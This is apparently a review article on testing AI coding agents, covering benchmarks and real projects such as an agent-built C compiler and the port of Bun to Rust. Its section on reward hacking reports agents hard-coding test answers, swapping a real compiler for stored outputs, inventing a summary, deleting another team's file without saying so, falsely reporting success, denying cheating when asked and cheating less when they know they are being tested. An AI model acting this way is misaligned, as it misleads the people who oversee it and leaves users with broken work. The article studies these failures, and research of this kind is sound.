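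A short skill that Luu wrote himself scored highest. It told agents to list likely mistakes and alternative readings before writing any code, and to choose inputs on which the right and wrong versions differ, preferably asymmetric ones. This is close to designing tests around characteristic failures. But agents ignored much of the skill, including the instruction to work out risky results again in a fresh conversation. In one run the agent correctly identified the bit order as risky and checked it separately, but still tested it with a symmetrical input.

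That score is also weak evidence by itself. If all 30 conditions had the same 50% chance of success and 160 runs each, the best one would finish about 8 points above average by luck. Luu warns against reading much into the order. The experiment can't show which technique is best, because it tested one model in one scaffold on one compression format, and agents barely used the techniques. Zstd has an exact specification and a lot of bit manipulation, so agents would probably make different mistakes in other kinds of software.

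The task family can show only that naming a technique does not ensure that an agent applies it where the bugs are. The logs support this conclusion across more than two dozen instructions, and it does not depend on small differences in score. Luu found, though he did not measure it, that agents do better when a person sets up a sound test structure, looks at the results and corrects them.

### Twenty requests in a row

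A mistake that an agent's own tests miss spreads to later patches if the agent builds on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) introduces BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests run after every request, but the agent never learns the result.

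Ten models completed an average of 95% of single requests when each request started from the developers' code. They completed 51% of the chains of requests, meaning that the final code passed all the hidden tests. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of the chains. The agent got through the chain without missing a request or breaking an earlier test in only 39% of attempts.

Most of that fall is to be expected over 20 requests in a row. If each had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed 36% of the time. The better evidence that mistakes spread is that after one unnoticed mistake, the next request failed 18 percentage points more often on average. Some of those requests were harder to begin with, but agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' code.

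When every earlier request had passed its hidden tests, agents did only about 1 point worse on their own code than on the developers' code, so agent-written code was not in itself the problem.

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents submitted work because their own tests passed, even though those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Asking another model to review the work did not help much either. The ten models each judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and were right 53% of the time on average. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These were difficult cases, since agents had already submitted all the wrong implementations as finished, but a second check is meant to catch such mistakes.

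The researchers then sent the agent one message after each failed request, saying that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests with the message, compared with 8% to 30% during the next request without it. Once the agent had fixed a mistake, the following request failed no more often than usual. Restarting the agent without the message did not help, so the gain did not come merely from another attempt.

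For the two models tested, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling it three times only that something was wrong. With the repairs, however, the share of chains in which the agent at some point broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

These gains are close to a best case, because the message came from the same hidden tests that determined the final score. A user or a separate test suite would miss some failures and raise false alarms. False alarms may not matter much if they are rare. In another experiment with two models, wrongly rejecting 10% of correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them eliminated most of the gain.

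The 51% may be slightly too low. Models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and people have not yet reviewed every request, so some may omit behaviour that the tests require. For 16% of the chains, none of the ten models succeeded on the first attempt, which could be because the work is difficult, the tests are unfair, or both.

### Where agent-written tests helped

Agent-written tests have helped when something other than the agent supplied the correct answers. In *Test vs Mutant*, one agent keeps writing mutants that a second agent's tests miss, and the second agent adds tests to catch them. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, the resulting tests had a fault detection rate 8.56% higher than the best earlier method based on language models and 50.20% higher than EvoSuite, a tool that searches for tests automatically. In a small trial on Python projects, the method's tests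 exposed 11 of 12 bugs.

The agents worked from the correct version of each program, so they never had to write tests from faulty code. Their tests would be useful for catching faults introduced later, but writing them is easier than finding a mistake in code the agent has just written. SAGA's model-written contest tests also relied on a known correct program.

Training a model to write tests may also make it better at fixing bugs. *SWEPatchTest* trained Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, on records of agents fixing bugs, then added records of agents writing tests, selected for suites that were good at separating correct from incorrect patches. With the added records, the model's average success rate rose from 67.5% to 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, from 55.1% to 63.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 46.6% to 50.7% on SWE-bench Pro. It also needed fewer steps, 81 instead of 107 on SWE-bench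 Verified.

The additional records roughly tripled the amount of training data, and the team did not try adding the same amount of ordinary repair work, so some of the improvement may come from more training of any kind. Choosing the test-writing records more carefully helped only slightly. With equal amounts of data, selecting test suites by their results on many patches scored 0.2 to 1.0 points higher than selecting them by their result on the reference patch alone.

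## Experiments on agents that pass tests or report success without doing the work

An agent can satisfy a check without doing what the user asked. It might store the expected answers in its program, weaken the tests, or report work it never did. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Better tests expose some forms of it, but testing the code can't reveal a false report.

### Gaming and honest mistakes

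*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. Taken literally, this includes honest mistakes, because nobody intends a bug, and code with a bug that the tests miss still scores highly. An honest mistake passes because the tests happen to miss a fault in a real attempt at the request, whereas a gamed program passes because it exploits the check, for example by recognising the test's inputs.

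The pass rate may not show which of these happened. Suppose one agent writes `last_n` with the faulty slice `xs[-n:]`, and another writes a function that always returns `[30, 40]`:

| Test | `xs[-n:]` | Always `[30, 40]` |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: last two of `[10, 20, 30, 40]` | Pass | Pass |
| Held-out: last two of `[10, 20, 30, 40, 50]` | Pass | Fail |
| Held-out: last zero of `[10, 20, 30, 40]` | Fail | Fail |

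If the held-out suite contains only the test with *n* = 0, both programs' scores fall from 100% to 0%. Many ordinary inputs would distinguish the two programs, and so would reading the code. Even these checks leave some cases unclear, such as when an agent loosens a mock assertion until its test passes. The agent may be hiding a failure, or it may think the original assertion was too strict.

### Features alone and in combination

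*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how much visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's program. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole program from a written specification. The reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

Each task has two test suites. The visible tests, 59 per task on average, exercise one feature at a time. The held-out tests, 93 on average, combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification tells the agent to expect such combinations, so the held-out tests are meant to add no new requirements. The measure is a simple difference:

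gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The agents could run the visible tests and revise their code. A program repeatedly prompted each agent for new versions, and two of its three search strategies used the score on the visible tests to decide which version to keep or build on. The team made about 2,000 runs with Codex (using GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenCode (using several other models).

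Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's held-out scores were on average 43 to 48 percentage points lower than its visible scores, depending on the search strategy. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one.

Longer tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), since some short programs have features that interact a lot and some long programs divide neatly into parts.

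### Does the gap measure gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. Most failures came from missed edge cases or features that did not work together. In one case, which the team does not consider deliberate, a database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns from a joined table.

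One run did contain an obvious exploit. Codex was supposed to write a C compiler, but its final program only looked up stored outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search strategy selected the lookup program because it had a higher visible score. Choosing between versions by visible tests alone can therefore discard genuine work that the agent has already done.

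A gap between visible and held-out results can also appear when nobody has tried to pass the visible tests. SpecBench ran its compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, a separate project that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as a `break` statement outside any loop. The gap arose because the project had used a suite of more than 900 C programs that checks whether valid code runs correctly, but not whether the compiler rejects invalid code.

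A gap of zero is not good evidence of honesty or quality either, because a compiler that does not work at all fails both suites and also has no gap. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without the held-out score.

Another experiment comes closer to separating a lack of incentive from a lack of ability. The researchers expanded the visible suite with tests that combine features. If agents could already make the features work together but had no reason to, these tests should have narrowed the gap. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop is about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. In those cases, the agents probably couldn't make the features work together.

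SpecBench therefore measures how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, whatever the reason. Its most useful finding for testers is that agents often build features that work on their own but fail when used together, so a suite should include tests that combine features.

An earlier version of the study has the same ambiguity. It counted 73.8% of the optimised GPU programs as reward hacking because they ran faster by themselves but did not speed up the model training that used them. But a real improvement to one small part of training may not speed up the whole. The researchers also had agents review their own work for signs of gaming. The version of this review that helped most on the GPU tasks lowered the rate there from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on a set of algorithm problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

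### Held-out tests compared with a model judge

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025, revised May 2026) studies gaming more directly. It gives agents 154 hard contest problems and lets them read and edit both the visible tests and the script that runs them. It hides a random 30% of each problem's tests from the agents, up to a maximum of ten.

The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To detect gaming, the researchers used the held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and language model judges. The judges read the problem and the agent's final program, but not the tests. People then reviewed the cases that any of these methods flagged.

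On the 145 problems with clear requirements, gaming was rare. Codex hard-coded answers to tests in 0.7% of them and Claude Code in 2.1%. Gemini CLI never did, though it altered the test script once. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. Codex hard-coded answers in four of these cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. An agent that cannot pass honestly seems more likely to cheat, so unfair tests can increase gaming as well as reject correct programs.

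The team put "heuristic" solutions in a separate category. For example, such a program might solve small inputs correctly but return a fixed guess for large ones. Claude Code wrote heuristic solutions for 20.7% of the clear problems. A heuristic could be a reasonable best effort if the agent explained its limitation, but it does not solve the problem as stated.

Held-out tests were an unreliable way of identifying gaming. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test:

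| What people found | Programs |
|---|---|
| Gaming | 7 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 |
| Honest but too slow | 3 |
| Honest but missed an edge case | 1 |

Each of the four honest programs failed only one held-out test. The tests missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every test. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so a study of only passing programs would leave them out.

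On the clear problems, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no confirmed case of gaming. The held-out tests added very little to its verdicts. On the nine unclear problems, it raised two false alarms and missed two confirmed cases. But the comparison of judges had only 12 confirmed cases across the clear and unclear problems. People also did not review every unflagged program, so cases that all the methods missed would have counted as honest.

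These results are consistent with SpecBench's because the two benchmarks use held-out tests for different purposes. EvilGenie's held-out tests are drawn at random from the same set of cases as the visible tests, so a genuine attempt that passes the visible tests will usually pass most of the held-out ones. SpecBench's held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check separately, so many genuine attempts fail them.

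Judging was also easier in EvilGenie, because hard-coded answers stand out in a short contest program. TestJack's auditor looks for them too. It is much harder to notice, in tens of thousands of lines, that a database's grouping code can't find a joined table's columns. Most of SpecBench's failures are honest mistakes, so even a perfect judge of gaming would not flag them. Gabor and colleagues also cite *ImpossibleBench*, in which judges did considerably worse on SWE-bench tasks than on contest problems.

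### Tasks that make gaming visible

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by designing tasks in which an honest agent and one that games the tests act differently. *ImpossibleBench* alters tests to contradict the task, so a correct program cannot pass them all. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used the same idea in two of their eight settings, where one test for each programming problem has a wrong expected answer and the agent may decline to submit. If the agent's program passes every test, it has followed the faulty test instead of the description.

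In another setting, an agent had to complete several small tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The scoring program checked only that every answer was present and correctly formatted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that the article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the scoring program, and invented a summary.

The same paper also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. In the programming and data-entry settings, the average rise was 301%, or roughly four times as much gaming. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Even so, training agents on weak tests may lead them to game other tasks too.

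Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted shortcuts in command-line tasks and automatically recorded when an agent took one. No judge or person has to interpret the code, but this method can measure only the kinds of cheating that the researchers thought of.

Even when an experiment plants an opportunity to cheat, it can be unclear whether taking it breaks the rules, and some apparent cheating disappears when the rules are explicit. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told to show "your ability to play chess" against a strong chess program. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it in its final answer. When the instructions defined its ability as what it could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five games. The model may have misunderstood the first instructions,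 or the definition may have made it clearer that using the engine was off limits.

### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 recent models on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the design: 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are nine of the results:

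| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting this. A test that measured only the free space would have passed.

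The intervals around these rates are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance. The average also doesn't show how a model's cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23 scores 8%, the same as one that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first model's cheating would be much easier for a developer to reproduce in a test.

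Instructions can greatly change how often agents cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest warning reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it made four models cheat more. These tasks involve breaking into systems, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary programming.

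Agents also cheat more when they see other agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Rejecting cheats does not stop them from spreading, so a team that lets agents read one another's submissions should remove the cheats that its tests catch.

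A low cheating rate in a test may not hold elsewhere if the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative, but Fable 5.2's low rate on Gray Swan's tests could have a similar explanation.

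### Reports that do not match the work

Some agents misreport what they did without tampering with the tests or the code. In *OverclaimBench* (November 2026), agents had to review a set of files containing planted defects. They often skipped some files without saying so, and missed more defects as a result.

A functional test can't catch a false claim in an agent's report, because it checks only how the program behaves. Suppose two agents submit identical code. One says truthfully that it did not check how the program handles large files, and the other falsely claims that it did. Both get the same test results. If the code works, the tests pass despite the false claim. A failing test would reveal a problem in the code, but not whether the agent knew about it. In a review task, the agent may not change any code, so there may be nothing new to test.

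False reports also occur in everyday work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In some cases, the agent falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work. The 2% rate is not comparable with Gray Swan's, which covers other kinds of cheating in scenarios the company chose.

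Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An agent's confident report can also mislead people who are looking for cheating. At first, peralice thought several of Fable 5.2's flagged runs were false alarms because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had described, and this changed what the solution did.

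To check an agent's report, someone has to compare it with the code and the log of the agent's actions. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, use language models to search logs for cheating because there are too many for people to read. Some claims are easy to check against the log. For example, if an agent says it reviewed 12 files but the log shows that it opened nine, the report is false. But an agent can open a file without examining it properly. Planting defects in the files helps test for this, because an agent that opens every file and still misses most of the defects has not reviewed the files well.

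## Reports from real projects: tests written as failures appeared

In most experiments on coding agents, researchers choose the tests before the agents start work. Developers who run agents on a real project can instead add a test whenever a new kind of mistake appears, and a few have described doing this in detail. Each project happened only once, so nobody knows how it would have gone with different tests.

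### A compiler written by 16 agents

The fullest account is Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. *SpecBench* later ran its tests on this compiler.

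Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' surroundings, especially the tests. He watched for mistakes and weaknesses and changed the setup in response:

| Weakness | Response |
|---|---|
| New features often broke old ones | Automatic tests of each change, with stricter rules against code that breaks something |
| Long test output filled the limited space for text the model can work with | A few printed lines, and a log file that puts each error and its cause on one line, where a text search finds both |
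| The model cannot judge time and would spend hours running tests | A fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests |
| Each session began with no memory of earlier ones | Progress notes that the agents had to keep up to date |
| All 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux build | An established compiler, GCC, as a reference for locating faults |

The rules for new code and the comparison with GCC help catch mistakes, while the other measures help agents use the tests they already have.

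With the fast option, each agent runs the same sample of tests every time, so a new failure points to a change in the code rather than in the choice of tests. Different agents get different samples. Sixteen independent 10% samples would together include about 81% of the tests, but sixteen 1% samples would include only about 15%, so fast runs do not replace full ones.

GCC solved a problem that arose when the agents moved on to Linux. With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. Building the kernel is one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini wrote a new test harness that separated the faults:

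1. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the agents' compiler had handled.
3. If the kernel failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search.

For example, if one of 64 files is at fault, halving the number of suspect files with each build finds it in six builds. Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these pairs took a further search.

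This procedure tests the compiler coarsely, by checking whether the kernel works. If the compiler translates a calculation wrongly but the kernel never depends on the result, the test passes.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a demanding one from GCC. It also built several databases and the game Doom. But new features and fixes still frequently broke old functions, despite the stricter rules. The agents also couldn't get the code that starts Linux on x86 processors below 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32. The compiler therefore uses GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would not show which compiler produced that code.

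### What random programs found

The suites that the compiler passed are fixed collections of programs. Someone soon tested the compiler on new programs, generated at random by Csmith and YARPGen, and posted the results on GitHub. The compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. A miscompiled program runs but does the wrong thing, and the compiler gives no warning.

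After seeing these results, Regehr (2026), whose research group created both generators, ran YARPGen on the compiler repeatedly. Whenever he found a miscompiled program, he used a tool to cut it down to a few lines, then asked the agent Codex to fix the fault and add a regression test. After 11 fixes, he found no further miscompilations in about 200,000 new programs from YARPGen or about 200,000 from Csmith.

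One fault was in division. The compiler often handled unsigned 32-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,294,967,295, as if they would fit into signed ones, which stop at 2,147,483,647. One miscompiled program divides 3,357,492,005 by 3, which should give 1,119,164,001. Treated as a signed number, 3,357,492,005 becomes −937,475,291, and the division gives −312,491,763. Dividing 12 by 3 gives 4 either way, so a test with small numbers would miss the mistake.

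According to Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 faults involved the size of integers or whether they were signed. A tester who had noticed this pattern could have written tests with values near the limits of each type. Regehr considers most of the faults typical of someone who has not read the C standard closely, and does not recall finding any like them in GCC.

*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026), an article from later the same month, reports 34 miscompilation bugs but does not list them, so the 11 described fixes are better documented. The larger number may include bugs found later or reflect a different way of counting.

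Regehr argues that the compiler would not have had these bugs if its developers had tested it with the generators from the start. The repairs support this, since they kept working on hundreds of thousands of new programs. But a different model made the repairs, working on a finished compiler with one short example at a time. By the end, the original agents often broke old functions when they made fixes, so they might have struggled more with these bugs.

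*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) quotes a review by Chris Lattner, creator of the compiler project LLVM, who thought that several of the compiler's design choices pointed to "optimization toward passing tests" instead of general solutions. But if the whole compiler had suited only its original tests, 11 fixes would hardly have been enough. Regehr notes that the compiler could easily have turned out that way.

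### Generators and their blind spots

Regehr calls any automatic check an executable oracle, and considers individual test cases a weak kind, even in large numbers. A test-case generator is stronger because it can produce a vast number of cases, including many that nobody would think to write. An agent also cannot pass by storing the expected answers, because each run generates new programs.

A generator supplies only the inputs and still needs an oracle. With Csmith, testers use differential testing, in which they compile each program with two compilers, or with and without optimisation, and compare what the two versions print. YARPGen tracks the value of each variable while it writes a program, so it can also predict the correct output.

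Both methods require programs with only one correct result. The C standard leaves the outcome of some operations undefined, such as adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large for their type. Two correct compilers can then produce different results. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes how YARPGen avoids this. For instance, if `a + b` would be too large, YARPGen writes `a - b` instead.

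In two years, the random program generator YARPGen found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler, although other generators had already tested some of these compilers heavily. RISE, an industry group that supports software for RISC-V processors, runs Csmith and YARPGen continuously on GCC to find bugs that GCC's own test suite misses. In 2026, SemiAnalysis described a similar search of ptxas, an NVIDIA compiler for graphics chips. With help from Codex and Claude, an engineer found 40 miscompiled programs in three days and about 80 after another week, though some probably had the same cause. Compilers written by people can therefore also pass their usual tests and then fail on random programs. Claude's C Compiler differs mainly in how basic its bugs are.

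Livinskii and colleagues point out that any generator eventually stops finding many new bugs in a given compiler because it never produces certain inputs. Random tests of contest programs can level off for the same reason. The version of YARPGen they describe produces no function calls, text strings or pointer arithmetic, and has only limited support for loops and decimal fractions. Csmith covers some of these features, which is one reason to use both.

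A long test run can also miss rare faults. Livinskii and colleagues found that one bug might affect 1% of generated programs, another 0.01% and another 0.0001%. At the lowest rate, 200,000 programs have only about an 18% chance of including one that exposes the bug.

Regehr found all 11 bugs with YARPGen, and fixing them also removed the failures that Csmith had been finding so often. The two generators had apparently been exposing much the same faults, so the clean Csmith run adds less assurance than an independent search would.

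Neither generator tests whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, since both produce only valid ones. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, the software researcher Derek Jones reports trying rarely used features and odd cases in C. The compiler handled many of them, but it accepted code that C forbids, such as arithmetic on whole data structures. *SpecBench* found the same weakness. Jones recommends adding an existing set of tests for the C standard's 80 sections on such constraints.

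Jones also found code for an optimisation that the compiler does not perform. Comparing outputs cannot reveal this, because an optimisation should change a program's speed but not its result. Regehr suggests counting the instructions the compiled program executes and using GCC's count as a baseline. An agent could then see where its compiler produces slow code.

Most projects have no second program to compare with. For these, Regehr suggests combining checks that an agent cannot satisfy in the same lazy way. His example is a compiler analysis that works out which bits of a number are known before the program runs. One check rejects an analysis that makes false claims, and another measures how many bits the analysis identifies. An analysis that claims nothing passes only the first check, and one that claims everything does well only on the second. With access to both checks, Codex wrote better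 analyses than any Regehr had seen in LLVM or in his own group's research.

### Porting Bun to Rust

When a program is translated into another language, the old version shows what the new one should do. Few other common kinds of project start with such a reference program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a translation of Bun, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser. In May 2026, Sumner, Bun's creator, used up to 64 agents at a time to translate 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000. He hoped to eliminate many memory errors, which Rust's compiler can often catch before a program runs.

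Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old version and the agents' translation. On Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. The team wrote the suite for the old version, so the agents' mistakes in translation could not have affected the expected results. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that they were running before he merged the new code.

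At least two other Claude agents reviewed each change without seeing the first agent's reasoning, with instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they noticed that the new code would free memory that another library was still using and would later free again. The code had compiled without errors.

Sumner responded to repeated mistakes by changing the agents' instructions instead of fixing their code by hand. When he asked the agents to make the program compile, they replaced some faulty functions with placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

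It is unclear from this account how many faults the reviewers missed. In BOBA-Bench, models did little better than chance when judging difficult finished work. Bun's reviewers had an easier job in one respect, because they could compare against the original code.

All the tests passed on 14 May. By early July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. He explains four cases:

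| Cause | Effect | Condition that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rust removes certain debugging checks from the version users get, and one of them contained a necessary step | Automatic page updates failed in some React projects | Running the release version |
| A Rust function refuses data of odd length, but the old code ignored the last byte | Bun crashed | UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes after its opening marker |
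| An agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the old code used 2,048 | Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and crashed beyond that | A very large project |
| The new code processed colour markers after inserting text into a message instead of before | The package name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` | A package name displayed as a link |

More than a million checks had missed all four mistakes. Two of them involve familiar kinds of test input, an odd length and a very large size. The team could also have looked for the first kind of mistake by searching the code for debugging checks that have side effects. Comparing the old and new versions on generated files would probably have exposed the crash on odd-length text, without anyone having to write the expected output.

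The figure of 19 is an early count. Most users had not yet tried the Rust version, because its first stable release came six weeks later, on 20 August (Bun, 2026). *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical article by Piirainen, a long-time user, reports that Sumner had promised this release for 7 July and then repeatedly postponed it. The release also contained many new features, so the delay does not measure faults in the translation. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 fixed issues in an October update, but such totals can include old bugs and missing features, so they are not a reliable count of translation errors either.

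After the merge, the team also began continuously fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript, CSS and YAML. The fuzzer generates random inputs, then creates more by varying the ones that reach new code. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. This kind of fuzzing detects crashes but can miss wrong results.

Bun could take expected results from Node.js, the established program it aims to replace. Between versions 1.3 and 1.4, Bun added 1,517 tests from Node's suite.

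Users supplied tests too. Prisma, which hosts applications running on Bun, had seen two serious faults in the old version. One was a memory leak. In a test that repeatedly read the same stored file, the old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads. The other fault appeared when Prisma paused a machine and later restarted it. The old version treated dead database connections as live, so new requests waited forever, whereas the Rust version recovered. Both faults had reached a stable release despite Bun's large test suite. Prisma claims only that the Rust version fixed the failures it had seen, not that such connections can no longer fail.

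Bun's better result may not be due to its tests. Its agents translated a working program at about eight times the cost, while the compiler's agents used an older model and started from nothing. People also looked for faults differently, using random programs in one project and mostly ordinary use in the other. Either project is enough to disprove a general claim, such as that code passing 99% of a large test suite must be free of basic faults, but the two can't show how often such faults occur. They also can't show how much any one testing measure helped, because the developers changed many things at once. Sumner and Carlini both work for Anthropic, which made the models they used, and projects that fail early are less likely to get a detailed write-up.

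### Product faults that a laboratory's tests missed

Anthropic has also published accounts of faults in its own products. These faults were in the software that runs its models, not in patches submitted by an agent, but they show how tests can miss a drop in quality that users notice.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, covers three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. In a test made up of single requests, a fault that affects 0.8% of them can lower the average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. But the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same wrong server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly.

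Another fault, in a compiler, sometimes made a fast method of finding the most likely next words return completely wrong ones, but only with certain settings and batch sizes. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the fault in December 2024 with a workaround for a different problem. They removed the workaround in August 2025, when they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

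Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It added that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks only the final answer may miss them. The company said it would use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published seven months later in April 2026, traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the scaffold and its settings. The first change reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results with less reasoning, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

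The second change was supposed to make Claude Code delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step, so the agent forgot why it had made its edits. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. To catch it, a test would have to leave a session idle, resume it and continue for more than one step, because the first deletion was correct.

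Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related repositories, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but testing on one known bug does not show how many other bugs the reviewer would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

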